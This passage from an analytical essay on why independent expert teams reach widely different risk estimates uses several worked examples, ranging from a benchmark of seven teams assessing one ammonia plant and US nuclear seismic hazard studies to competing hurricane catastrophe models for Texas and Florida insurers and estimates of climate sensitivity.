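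As with motivated reasoning, an outsider will find it hard to detect departures from Bayesian reasoning from the estimates alone. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that a third party who has only the transcript of a finite exchange of probabilities can never rule out that the speakers were perfect Bayesians. A regulator who hears one analyst repeat 20% and another repeat 0.1% for a year therefore learns almost nothing about whether either is being reasonable.

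## Experiments that give several teams the same problem

Two analysts may disagree because they know different things or because they have drawn different conclusions from the same things, and their estimates alone don't show which. An experiment can separate these causes by giving several teams the same dossier on one system and keeping the teams apart while they work. If the answers still differ, the cause should lie in the analysts' choices, such as which failures they include and how they fill gaps in the dossier. The organizers can also choose teams that gain nothing from a high or low answer, which removes the most obvious incentives.

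### The first European benchmarks

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in Ispra, Italy, began running exercises of this kind in the 1980s. An early one concerned the reliability of engineered systems, and Aniello Amendola described its lessons in 1986. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the error range each team put around its own estimate was much narrower than the spread between the teams. Anyone who commissioned only one analysis would have had a poor idea of how far a second team's might differ.

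By 1987 the JRC had moved on to major industrial hazards, again asking expert teams to study the same plant independently. The plant was an ammonia store, according to one team's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Another entry describes a plan for one team to run a risk program called SAFETI twice, first quickly with default settings and then in detail with data prepared by hand. A Dutch ministry would run the quick version independently. Any difference between the two quick runs would come from the people running the program, while the first team's own two runs would differ because of the method.

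### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The most detailed results come from ASSURANCE, a project that the JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory coordinated from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, including a consultancy, a British regulator and an Italian university, assessed a real plant that supplied ammonia to a fertilizer factory. The plant had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and saw the answers to each other's questions.

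Each team looked for possible accidents on its own and then assessed eleven that the group had agreed on. Six of the teams calculated annual frequencies. After comparing the first results, the organizers specified some facts about the plant that the teams had interpreted differently, and the six teams recalculated. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the accidents.

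| Accident | First ratio | Ratio after common assumptions | Final range, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 | 1 in 1.25 million to 1 in 220,000 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 | 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 480 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 | 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 125 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 million |
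| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 | 1 in 670 million to 1 in 210,000 |

The teams that gave the highest and lowest first estimates for the 10-inch pipe both started from a rate of one mechanical rupture per 10 million meter-years. The low team assumed that 100 meters of pipe were in use for 20 hours a year. The high team assumed only 10 meters but 8,000 hours of use, and added damage from outside, which accounted for most of its estimate. Once everyone assumed 10 meters and 8,000 hours, the spread fell from 20,000 to 6. Most of the spread had come from different assumptions about the plant, which the teams could have settled by asking the operator.

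A phone call would not have resolved the teams' disagreement about the truck unloading arm. One team divided its failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects a flange badly. The failure databases covered only the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest would have been 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but it may also have been the most thorough, since drivers do sometimes pull away with the hose attached.

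For the truck's tank, the common assumptions made matters worse, because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

The remaining differences came partly from the choice of failure data. Some teams used different databases, and some took different numbers from the same one. Some also applied a correction for vibration and corrosion that others left out. The teams had the same dossier but not all the same failure statistics, so part of the spread came from differences in evidence.

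The teams also had to calculate how far an ammonia cloud would travel. For a ruptured ship's tank in stable air and a light wind, their estimates of how far from the tank at least 1% of people would die ranged from 65 meters to 10 kilometers. One reason was that their estimates of how much ammonia evaporates when it spills onto water varied from 8% to 60%. For the refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole tank disappeared and released its contents at once. Others assumed that the inner steel wall failed but the outer concrete wall held, and one team assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk, ahead of failure data and the choice of gas model.

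Five teams produced comparable maps of the final risk. The average distance at which a permanent resident would have a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of dying in an accident ranged from 125 to 1,310 meters. For a chance of 1 in a million, it ranged from 820 to 1,676 meters. The teams' results look closer together on a map than in the frequency table because risk falls steeply with distance, so a tenfold difference in frequency may move the line by only a few hundred meters. One kilometer falls within both ranges, so a town planner deciding whether to allow houses there would still face conflicting estimates. The largest number of people affected in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000, although the organizers had invented a denser population than the real one.

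The six teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked in likelihood than on their frequencies. All of them put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team, which counted the independent failures needed for each accident instead of estimating frequencies, put it among the most likely, because one or two failures would be enough to cause it. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers doesn't measure how strong each one is. The disagreement came from model structure rather than data, since no change to the seventh team's data would have made it agree with the others.

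### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

Two American studies from the 1980s used nearly the same design on a much larger scale. Both estimated how often the ground would shake harder than a given level at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, where the historical record covers about 300 years and instruments have covered only the last few decades. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes both methods. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked 11 experts where and how often earthquakes occur and five others how the shaking weakens with distance, then combined their answers in a simulation for 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) used six teams of earth scientists and covered 56 of the same sites.

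Livermore's probabilities were higher than EPRI's. Livermore later removed much of the gap by changing how it questioned its own experts, though the original difference was also consistent with the sponsors' incentives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid for Livermore's study, and EPRI's was paid for by a group of utilities, which would have to pay for stronger plants.

Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur in a zone with the equation log N = a − bm, where N is the number of earthquakes and m is the magnitude. Livermore had originally asked each expert for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each. A small uncertainty in b produced a large uncertainty in the number of large earthquakes, because an error of 0.1 in b changes N by a factor of 2.5 at magnitude 4 and by a factor of 5 at magnitude 7.

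Those doubts raise the mean even if they leave the expert's central estimate alone. Suppose the uncertainty about N follows a lognormal curve, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and let s be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of N. Then

mean / median = e^(s²/2)

The mean is about 14 times the median if one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, but only 1.3 times the median if it corresponds to a factor of two. An expert who becomes this much more confident lowers the mean by a factor of 11 without changing the median.

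In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, using interviews instead of questionnaires. It showed the earthquake experts the historical rates beside the curves that their earlier answers implied, then asked them for rates at two magnitudes instead of values for a and b. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainties shrank at every magnitude. Sobel reports that the mean annual probability of exceeding 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new earthquake rates alone lowered it by a factor of about 5. The new shaking estimates lowered it by a factor of 1 to 10, though the shaking experts had also just attended a workshop on recent research. The revision brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's, and the largest remaining differences were at sites on soil or with few earthquakes.

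The revised figures still depend heavily on whether one reads the mean or the median. Those for the Arkansas plant are typical.

| Peak acceleration | Median annual probability | Mean annual probability | 85th percentile ÷ 15th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05g | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 790 | 26 |
| 0.25g | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 80 |
| 1g | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 580,000 | 800 |

A mean also gives a lot of influence to whoever gives the highest estimate. If four experts say 1 in 100,000 and a fifth says 1 in 1,000, their median is 1 in 100,000 but their mean is about 1 in 4,800, nearly all of it from the fifth. This mattered in practice to the US Department of Energy, which owned the Savannah River nuclear site. In a standard on earthquake hazards, DOE (1992) showed Livermore's mean for that site with and without "LLNL-AE5", apparently one of the five shaking experts. When DOE compared the two studies'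 shaking models with eastern US data, several of them fitted, so the measurements could not fully settle who was right.

Experts also disagreed about whether to summarize the estimates with the median or the mean. Jean Savy, who worked on the Livermore study, recommended the median for designing a research laboratory. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, the regulator's guidance from the early 1990s also used a median, of 1 in 100,000 a year, as the reference for new plants. *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America* (McGuire, 2012) cites a recommendation to use the mean instead. In the Arkansas figures, that choice changes the result by a factor of two to ten, even for people who accept every expert's input.

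The dispute led to a formal procedure for running expert panels and eventually to a shared model. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC spent four years developing the model together.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers outside catastrophe risk have run cleaner versions of the experiment by giving every team the same dataset. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

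The analysts' prior beliefs about the answer did not readily explain the differences, nor did their expertise or other analysts' ratings of their work. This counts against the idea that people simply find what they expect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, which the question allowed because "more likely" can mean either the raw difference between two groups of players or the difference that remains after adjusting for position and league. Teams that interpret the question differently should get different numbers, as the ammonia teams did with their different ruptures.

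In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), 164 teams tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in a European stock index future. For the yearly change in market efficiency, the median estimate was −1.1%, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points and the middle 80% spanned 27.3. One team reported an increase of 74,491%. Judging by the typical team's standard error, sampling error alone would have spread the middle half over only about 3.4 points.

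The results depended heavily on how each team measured "efficiency." Some compared price movements over seconds with those over minutes, while others compared days with months. Teams that used the shorter intervals tended to find a decline in efficiency. The teams differed less on more concrete questions, such as clients' share of trading.

The organizers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so nobody needed a striking result. They also let the teams revise their work after reading reviewers' comments and the five best-rated papers. By the end, the spread of the middle half of results had fallen by 47% and that of the middle 80% by 68%. Most teams had underestimated how much their results would differ, although the organizers rewarded accurate guesses. The teams in the early Ispra benchmark had made a similar mistake with their error ranges.

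### From averages to tails

The soccer study's factor of three is a spread in odds ratios and the ammonia plant's factor of 14,000 is a spread in annual frequencies, so comparing them doesn't show that tails are thousands of times harder to estimate. The range from highest to lowest also tends to grow as more teams join, which makes it a poor way to compare seven teams with 164.

The habit of underestimating disagreement and the effect of vague questions probably carry over to tail probabilities, but the size of the spread does not. Teams estimating an average effect have plenty of observations, so largely the same data constrain their answers even when their methods differ. Far out in the tail, estimates depend mostly on the assumed curve, which is why the generalized Pareto curves discussed earlier diverged so much. In the Arkansas figures, the ratio between the 85th and 15th percentiles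 likewise grows from 26 to 800 as the shaking gets stronger, although those percentiles include each expert's own uncertainty as well as the differences between experts.

McGuire found a gentler increase in estimating how much a mean hazard estimate would change if other experts repeated the study with the same information. The standard deviation of the result was at least 25% of the mean for shaking with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, and at least 35% for 1 in a million. These figures are small partly because they describe an average over a panel. McGuire divides the standard deviation between teams by √6 to get the uncertainty of a six-team average, so a client who hires only one of the six should expect about 2.4 times as much variation. McGuire also warns that the real uncertainty is higher than these minimums for many sites.

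### Spread without a stake, and without an answer key

The ammonia, soccer and finance teams disagreed widely even though they had no obvious stake in a high or low number. A large spread is therefore not evidence of bias by itself, because modeling choices and judgment are enough to produce one. Incentives may widen it. But organizers cannot remove the teams' professional habits. Lauridsen and colleagues list national approaches to risk and regulatory rules among the influences on the ammonia teams. A team used to satisfying a cautious regulator may stay cautious when no regulator is involved.

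The ammonia results probably exaggerate the disagreement between real consultants in one respect. The plant's staff had little involvement, whereas a paid consultant would find out facts such as how long a pipe is in use. But the spread of estimates for the truck unloading arm hardly fell when the organizers supplied such facts.

Agreement between teams would not have shown that they were right either. The ten meters of pipe in ASSURANCE were a convention, and European authorities have since gone further in using shared conventions. PreventionWeb's *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks* reports that eight teams assessed two fictitious sites using a common set of accident scenarios. This should reduce the confusion over words like "rupture", but if the common set leaves out an important accident, all eight teams will miss it.

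Experiments can show who was right about some parts of a risk analysis. Joe Chang and Simon Gant coordinated an exercise in which modelers simulated real ammonia releases, including 1983 trials in the Nevada desert that each released 10 to 41 tonnes. The organizers could then compare the calculated clouds with measured ones.

If two estimates of an accident's frequency differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one must be off by a factor of about 118 (the square root of 14,000) or more. The estimates alone do not show which is closer to the truth, but records from many similar plants could. Over ten years, 1,000 comparable truck unloading arms should fail about 21 times if the highest ASSURANCE estimate is right, and almost certainly not at all if the lowest is. For the refrigerated tank, even the highest estimate implies only a 0.5% chance of a rupture among 1,000 tanks in ten years, so a decade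 without one would give almost no reason to prefer one estimate over another.

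## Hurricane models run on the same insured properties

Insurers do something close to the ammonia experiment every year when they run several catastrophe models on the same list of insured buildings and compare the estimated losses. Each firm that sells these models has some insurance claims that the others haven't seen, but they all use the same public record of past hurricanes. Much of the difference between their estimates should therefore come from how they built the models.

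### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model simulates storms, calculates the wind at each property, converts the wind into damage, applies the terms of each insurance policy, and ranks the resulting annual losses. Modelers can base each step partly on measurements, but they have to use judgment for the rest.

Modelers who file with Florida's regulator take the track and strength of past hurricanes from the National Hurricane Center's Atlantic database, using the years since 1900. Florida International University's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model 8.2* (2023) counts 68 hurricanes that struck Florida in 122 years. That is too few to show what could happen on each stretch of coast, so the university simulates 61,000 years of storms. Its model closely matches the statewide total, with 69 storms per 122 years, but it has to fill gaps in the local record. In northwest Florida, the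 record has no Category 4 landfalls and one Category 5. In the model, a Category 4 makes landfall there about every 53 years and a Category 5 about every 500.

Some of the choices behind these storms have data to support them. The university drew the distance from a storm's center to its strongest winds from a gamma distribution, which it had found to be a good fit, and limited that distance to between 4 and 120 miles. It had no data source for the random shifts in where simulated storms start, and assumed that all plausible shifts were equally likely. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025), one firm's latest model revision raised average losses in Florida by 8.1%, and the largest single increase, 7.7%, came from updating the historical and simulated storms.

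The model then calculates the peak wind at each building from the storm's size, strength and forward speed and the roughness of the ground. Measurements tend to be scarcest where the wind is strongest. *North Atlantic Hurricane Models Version 23.0 (Build 2250)* (Moody's RMS, 2023) notes that most wind gauges around Hurricane Michael's landfall in 2018 failed. Florida International University checks its model against "observed" winds from Hurricane Andrew in 1992, but these are also partly calculated, because they come from aircraft measurements adjusted down to the surface.

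A damage curve converts wind into an average repair cost, as a share of the building's value. Modelers draw separate curves for wood, masonry and manufactured homes, and adjust them for age, height and local building codes. Florida's standards, which Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Hurricane Reference Model Version 4.0* (2023) reproduces, require evidence from at least one of insurance claims, physical tests, structural analysis or inspections after storms. Few houses have been through the most violent winds, so modelers rely more on engineering and judgment for the top of the curve. They also have to interpret insurers' records. In its 2025 update, Moody's RMS began treating buildings that insurers had coded as "non-combustible" as masonry instead of light metal, after reviewing how insurers use the code. This lowers the modeled losses for portfolios with such buildings, even though the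 buildings and storms are the same.

The effect of policy terms such as deductibles depends on how damage varies from house to house. Suppose two houses each have a $6,000 deductible and the damage curve predicts an average of $30,000 in damage. If both suffer $30,000, the insurer pays a total of $48,000. If one is undamaged and the other suffers $60,000, the average is the same, but the insurer pays $54,000. The model therefore needs the whole distribution of damage at each wind speed. Modelers usually also add *demand surge*, the rise in the price of labor and materials after a disaster. If the policy excludes flooding, they leave out damage from the storm surge. This assumes that claims adjusters can separate wind damage from water damage in a house that had both.

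Finally, the model adds up the losses in each simulated year and ranks the years. In a simulation of 10,000 years, the 100th-largest annual total is the 100-year loss and the tenth-largest is the 1,000-year loss. Some models instead give each simulated storm its own annual rate and calculate the exceedance curve from those rates. The loss figure also depends on whether the curve shows the whole year's losses or only the year's largest event. For one Texas portfolio, Verisk's 50-year loss is $4.3 billion for the year's total but $3.9 billion for the largest event.

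### One Texas portfolio, four models

That portfolio belongs to the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), the state's coastal windstorm insurer. TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* lists 281,072 structures in November 2024, insured for up to $125 billion. In October 2025 the broker Aon presented results from four commercial models, and Murphy attached those results to the memo on TWIA's funding. The table shows the annual losses each model produces, in billions of dollars, using storm rates that match the long-term historical average. The losses include damage from thunderstorms as well as hurricanes, but not storm surge or the cost of handling claims.

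| Return period | Verisk | Moody's RMS | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.42 |
| 100 years | 7.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 years | 20.1 | 18.4 | 14.2 | 12.8 | 1.57 |
| 10,000 years | 27.2 | 33.6 | 31.1 | 20.4 | 1.65 |

This spread is far smaller than the ammonia plant's factor of 14,000, but it matters to TWIA because the choice of model changes the 50-year loss, which sets its required funding, by almost $1.3 billion. The gap was about the same a year later, when TWIA ran the four models on a portfolio with 12% higher limits. The highest 50-year loss was 1.44 times the lowest, and the ratio at 1,000 years was still 1.57.

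The order of the models is less stable. An earlier edition of TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives results for November 2022 from older versions of the same four models. Impact Forecasting had the second-highest 100-year loss then, at 5.0% of the total insured limits, but the lowest in the 2025 comparison, at 4.0%. Changes in the mix of insured buildings may account for some of the fall. On the same November 2024 portfolio, the software update from version 23 to version 25 alone cut the 1,000-year loss by 12% in Cotality's model and by 8% in Moody's RMS's model.

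### The same loss at different odds

The table fixes the probability and compares dollars. An insurer that wants to know how likely it is to run out of money needs the opposite comparison, which fixes the loss and compares return periods. Interpolating between the published points gives these figures:

| Annual loss | Verisk | Moody's RMS | Impact Forecasting | Cotality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.2 billion | 100 years | about 145 | about 190 | almost 200 |
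| $20.1 billion | 1,000 years | about 1,400 | about 2,600 | about 9,000 |

At the larger loss, models that differ by a factor of 1.57 in dollars differ by a factor of about nine in probability. The exceedance curve is steep there. If the chance of exceeding a loss L falls roughly as L^(−α) over some stretch of the curve, then

ratio of probabilities = (ratio of losses)^α

In Cotality's model, α is about 1.9 between the 100-year and 200-year losses, so a loss 1.43 times as large is about twice as rare. Between the 1,000-year and 10,000-year losses, α is about 5, so a loss 1.57 times as large is about ten times as rare. α probably rises partly because a storm can hit only a limited stretch of the coast, and a $20 billion loss is already 16% of the total value TWIA insures.

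So the models can agree fairly well for one decision and badly for another. For TWIA's required funding, they differ by 42%. A reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that agreed to pay only for losses above $20 billion would expect to pay about nine times as often under Verisk's model as under Cotality's.

Some of the difference far out in the tail is sampling noise. A filing with the Texas Department of Insurance lists Verisk's hurricane set as "10K", meaning 10,000 simulated years. Its 10,000-year loss is then simply the worst year in the simulation. Verisk's 5,000-year loss, the second worst, is only $19 million smaller, which is an accident of the draw and says nothing about the Texas coast. For a random sample of this length, the true return periods of the ranked losses have these 90% ranges:

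- The 100th-largest loss, nominally a 100-year loss, is really an 85-year to 119-year loss.
- The tenth-largest, nominally a 1,000-year loss, could be anything from a 640-year to an 1,840-year loss.
- The largest could be anything from a 3,300-year to a 195,000-year loss.

Noise therefore can't explain why Verisk's 100-year loss is almost a 200-year loss for Cotality. At $20 billion, noise could explain part of the factor-of-nine difference, especially if Cotality's simulation is also short. When Cotality switches to the higher storm rates that some insurers prefer, its losses rise at every return period up to 1,000 years, but its 10,000-year loss falls by 10%. More storms should not reduce losses in the worst years, so this suggests that the simulation might be short. Running a longer simulation reduces this kind of error, but it only estimates more precisely what the model's assumptions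 imply.

### Extreme gusts and offsetting differences

Aon also compared parts of the models, labeling the models A to D without saying which was which. In one comparison, it looked at their estimates of how often a gust above 170 mph would occur somewhere in the counties that TWIA covers.

| Model | One such storm every | Share of average annual loss | Average loss per such storm, in average years' losses |
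|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 years | 31% | 16 |
| B | 134 years | 16% | 21 |
| C | 61 years | 18% | 11 |
| D | 20 years | 46% | 9 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. If storms that come every 20 years cause 46% of the average annual loss, each must cost about nine times the average annual loss (0.46 × 20).

Models B and D differ by a factor of almost seven in frequency, but the historical record doesn't rule out either one. An estimated two or three hurricanes produced such gusts in Texas between 1900 and 2024, or one every 42 to 63 years. Model D implies about six such storms over those 125 years, with a 13% chance of three or fewer. Model B implies about one, with a 24% chance of two or more. Both models were run with storm rates meant to reflect current conditions, and these are higher than the historical average, which slightly favors model D's high frequency over model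 B's low one.

Yet at those same storm rates, the four models' 50-year losses differ by a factor of only 1.39. Model D's frequent gusts cost less per storm, relative to that model's average year, possibly in part because of where they occur. Model D has the strongest winds on the southern coast and the weakest on the northern coast, and TWIA insures far more property in the north. Galveston County holds 34% of its insured limits, while Cameron County, on the Mexican border, holds 4%. Gusts above 170 mph are also so rare in model B that one may indicate an exceptionally destructive storm.

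The models also differ in how much damage they predict to buildings. Models A, B and D have similar damage curves for older wood-frame houses, but for newer ones, model B predicts the most damage and model A the least. Over half of TWIA's exposure in single-family houses dates from before 1995, which limits how much the difference for newer houses affects the total predicted loss.

Aon ran the same three historical storms through Verisk's and Moody's RMS's models, using TWIA's current properties, so differences in storm frequency could not affect the results. For a repeat of the 1900 Galveston hurricane, Verisk's model gave a loss of $9.9 billion and Moody's RMS's gave $6.6 billion. Verisk's losses were also 45% higher for Hurricane Ike and 63% higher for Hurricane Harvey. But on the long-term curves, Verisk's losses are only 20% higher at 50 years and 9% higher at 1,000 years. The most likely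 explanation is that Moody's RMS's simulated storms are more frequent or more severe, which offsets much of the model's lower loss for any given storm. However, three storms are a small sample, and the curves also include thunderstorms.

Such offsets can arise unintentionally. Suppose a modeler overestimates the wind in past hurricanes and then adjusts the damage curves until the model reproduces the claims from those storms. The curves will understate the damage at a given wind speed by about enough to cancel the wind error, so the total loss will look right. Florida's standards require each component to be sound "without compensation for potential bias from other components." An offset that works for the houses and storms behind the claims may fail for newer houses, a different stretch of coast or a stronger hurricane. Two models with the same total loss may therefore agree much less about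 wind and damage than the total suggests.

### Florida's common test

Florida requires every firm that wants its model accepted to run the same exposure data, so its filings can be used to compare firms that did not appear in the Texas exercise. The state's commission has reviewed hurricane models since 1995 and accepts models from seven vendors, according to Insurance Journal. The table shows estimated losses in billions of dollars from three of the 2023 filings, for the homes and residential buildings covered by the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 2017. The Florida public model is from Florida International University, and KCC is Karen Clark & Company.

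| | Florida public model 8.2 | Moody's RMS 23 | KCC 4.0 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 20-year loss | 23.8 | 20.8 | 31.5 | 1.5 |
| 100-year loss | 42.4 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-year loss | 66.2 | 159.2 | 144.6 | 2.4 |
| Largest simulated loss | 111.7 | 778.2 | 244.5 | 7.0 |

The public model and Moody's RMS differ by less than 5% in average annual loss but by a factor of 2.4 in the 1,000-year loss. Moody's RMS estimates lower losses in ordinary bad years and much higher losses in extreme years, and these differences roughly cancel in the average. Someone who compared only average losses, which mostly determine a homeowner's premium, would conclude that the models agreed.

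The gap in probability is much wider than in Texas. A $66 billion loss is a 1-in-1,000-year event in the public model, about 1 in 130 for Moody's RMS and about 1 in 70 for KCC. The public model's 10,000-year loss, $82 billion, is smaller than KCC's 120-year loss. The bottom row of the table is a less fair comparison because the simulations differ in length, and a longer one has more chances to produce an extreme loss. The commission accepted all three models, so its approval means that a model meets the state's standards, not that it agrees with the others. It has since accepted a newer Moody's RMS model, version 25, until November 2027, according to a letter from its acting chair (Martin, 2025).

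The filings also give a range for each loss, from a 10% level to a 90% level. For the 100-year loss, Moody's RMS gives $32 billion to $89 billion, while Karen Clark & Company gives $76 billion to $79 billion. The narrower range mainly reflects a different calculation rather than a more certain model.

Both ranges describe how much the damage could vary in a storm of a given kind. They don't cover doubt about how often such storms occur. Suppose a storm hits n equally valuable houses, the damage to each has a standard deviation of c times its mean, and the errors for any two houses have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the total, relative to its mean, is then

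c √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 100,000 houses and c = 1, this is 0.3% if the errors are independent and 32% if the correlation is only 0.1. Independent errors average out over a large portfolio, but an error in the damage curve affects every house. KCC built its range from the variance at each location, and the range is so narrow that KCC probably treated most of the errors as independent. Moody's RMS took its range from the single simulated event whose average loss was closest to the figure in question, so the width depends on which event that was. Its 50-year range runs from $17 billion to $65 billion for the year's total, but only from $29 billion to $43 billion for the year's largest storm.

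At 100 years, the Moody's RMS range includes both of the other models' estimates, while KCC's range includes neither of the other two. At 1,000 years, the lower limit of the Moody's RMS range is $99 billion, well above the public model's estimate of $66 billion. As in the early European benchmarks, a modeler's own error range does not reliably predict another modeler's estimate.

### Which years count

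Before running any of these models, the user has to choose between long-term and near-term storm rates. Long-term rates match the average over the whole historical record. Near-term rates are meant to describe the next few years, on the grounds that Atlantic hurricanes go through active and quiet periods lasting decades and that the climate is changing.

This is a choice of reference class. Next year belongs both to the class of all years since 1900 and to the smaller class of years with a warm Atlantic. The vendors don't agree on how to define the smaller class, and some replace it with a forecast. The table shows how Murphy's four models produce their near-term rates and how much those rates raise losses on the November 2024 portfolio.

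| Model | Basis of near-term rates | 50-year loss | 100-year loss | 1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | Past years with warm seas | +6% | +9% | +2% |
| Cotality | Past years with warm seas, defined differently | +9% | +9% | +5% |
| Moody's RMS | Thirteen statistical forecasts for the next five years | +9% | +7% | +4% |
| Impact Forecasting | Simulated storms adjusted for climate trends | +6% | +7% | +3% |

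For this portfolio, the choice of rates matters much less than the choice of model. All four vendors agree that near-term losses are higher, and by similar amounts, even though they used different methods.

Estimating hurricane rates from warm years alone is simple and gives stable results, but it assumes that future warm years will resemble past ones, and it leaves less data. Hurricanes struck Florida 68 times in 122 years. If they arrive independently, the state's estimated annual rate has a standard error of about 12%. Using only half the years raises that to about 17%, so an analyst may be unable to tell whether a difference of 9% is real.

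Forecasts can account for current conditions, but they change from one edition to the next. Near-term rates raised Moody's RMS's 50-year loss for TWIA by 1% in version 21 of its model, 5% in version 23 and 9% in version 25, which covers 2025 to 2029. Impact Forecasting's adjustment depends on research from Columbia University and a blend of two scenarios for future emissions, so an analyst who uses it also adopts a view about climate policy. TWIA's committee recommended long-term rates for 2026. That is defensible but no more neutral than using near-term rates, because it treats Atlantic conditions in 1910 as being as relevant to next summer as those in 2020.

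### From a vendor's curve to a reinsurer's own view

Reinsurers and their brokers often start with a vendor's curve and adjust it to form what the industry calls a *view of risk*. Aon advises against relying on any of the four models alone and notes that their calibration to actual losses is based on "very sparse data."

Some adjustments add things the model leaves out. TWIA's staff add 15% for the cost of investigating and settling claims. Aon derives correction factors by comparing modeled losses with what insurers paid in past hurricanes. Other adjustments reflect knowledge of the insured buildings. TWIA requires a stricter building code and more inspections than much of Texas, so standard damage curves may overstate its losses. Aon suggests TWIA could change the assumed features of its houses, scale the losses up or down, or substitute its own damage curves, then check the result against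 detailed claims.

An insurer's buildings can also be more vulnerable than the vendor assumes. Guy Carpenter (2024), another reinsurance broker, evaluated version 23 of Moody's RMS's model and found that insurers' modeled losses tended to rise by more than the vendor had indicated. The vendor had assumed that a growing share of the industry's buildings was new and well built, which lowered its estimate of the increase, but the age of the buildings in most insurers' portfolios had stayed the same.

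These adjustments may improve each estimate without bringing the estimates closer together. Suppose two reinsurers both add 15% for claims handling and take off 10% for TWIA's inspections. One starts from Verisk's 100-year loss and ends at $7.5 billion, and the other starts from Cotality's and ends at $5.2 billion. The ratio between their estimates is unchanged. To narrow it, they would have to test the parts on which the models differ, for instance by checking each damage curve against TWIA's claims from houses where someone had measured the wind. They could use this check to improve the damage curves, but not to estimate how often a 170 mph gust reaches the Texas coast.

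## Estimates of climate sensitivity

Unlike the firms that sell hurricane models, climate scientists publish almost all of their evidence. For more than 40 years, these scientists have used it to estimate the same number, the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). ECS is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm, on average, if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. By convention, it leaves out very slow changes such as the loss of ice sheets.

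In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put equilibrium climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C without saying how likely that range was to contain the true value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, kept 4.5°C as the upper end through its first five reports. Its Sixth Assessment, in 2021, gave a 66% range of 2.5 to 4.0°C and a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.0°C. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, explain that very high values are hard to get from the physics of the atmosphere and imply more warming since the last ice age than actually happened.

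The range could stay the same for so long even as scientists learned more. Climate scientist Andrew Dessler, quoted on Skeptical Science, thinks Charney's range was far too narrow for what people knew in 1979.

### How symmetric errors produce a skewed tail

Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and warming also changes clouds and melts reflective snow. In 2007 Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used a simple relation to show how these feedbacks affect the uncertainty:

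warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks. If f is 0.65, the warming is 3.4°C. Lowering f by 0.13 reduces it to 2.5°C, but raising f by 0.13 increases it to 5.5°C. The same error in f therefore changes the warming about twice as much on the high side as on the low side.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of equilibrium climate sensitivity. Alexis Hannart and colleagues objected in 2009 that, by standard measures of spread, the range narrows almost in proportion to the uncertainty in the total feedback, f. If f follows a normal curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, there is about a 12% chance of warming above 6°C. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.10, a reduction of less than a quarter, nearly halves that chance, to about 7%.

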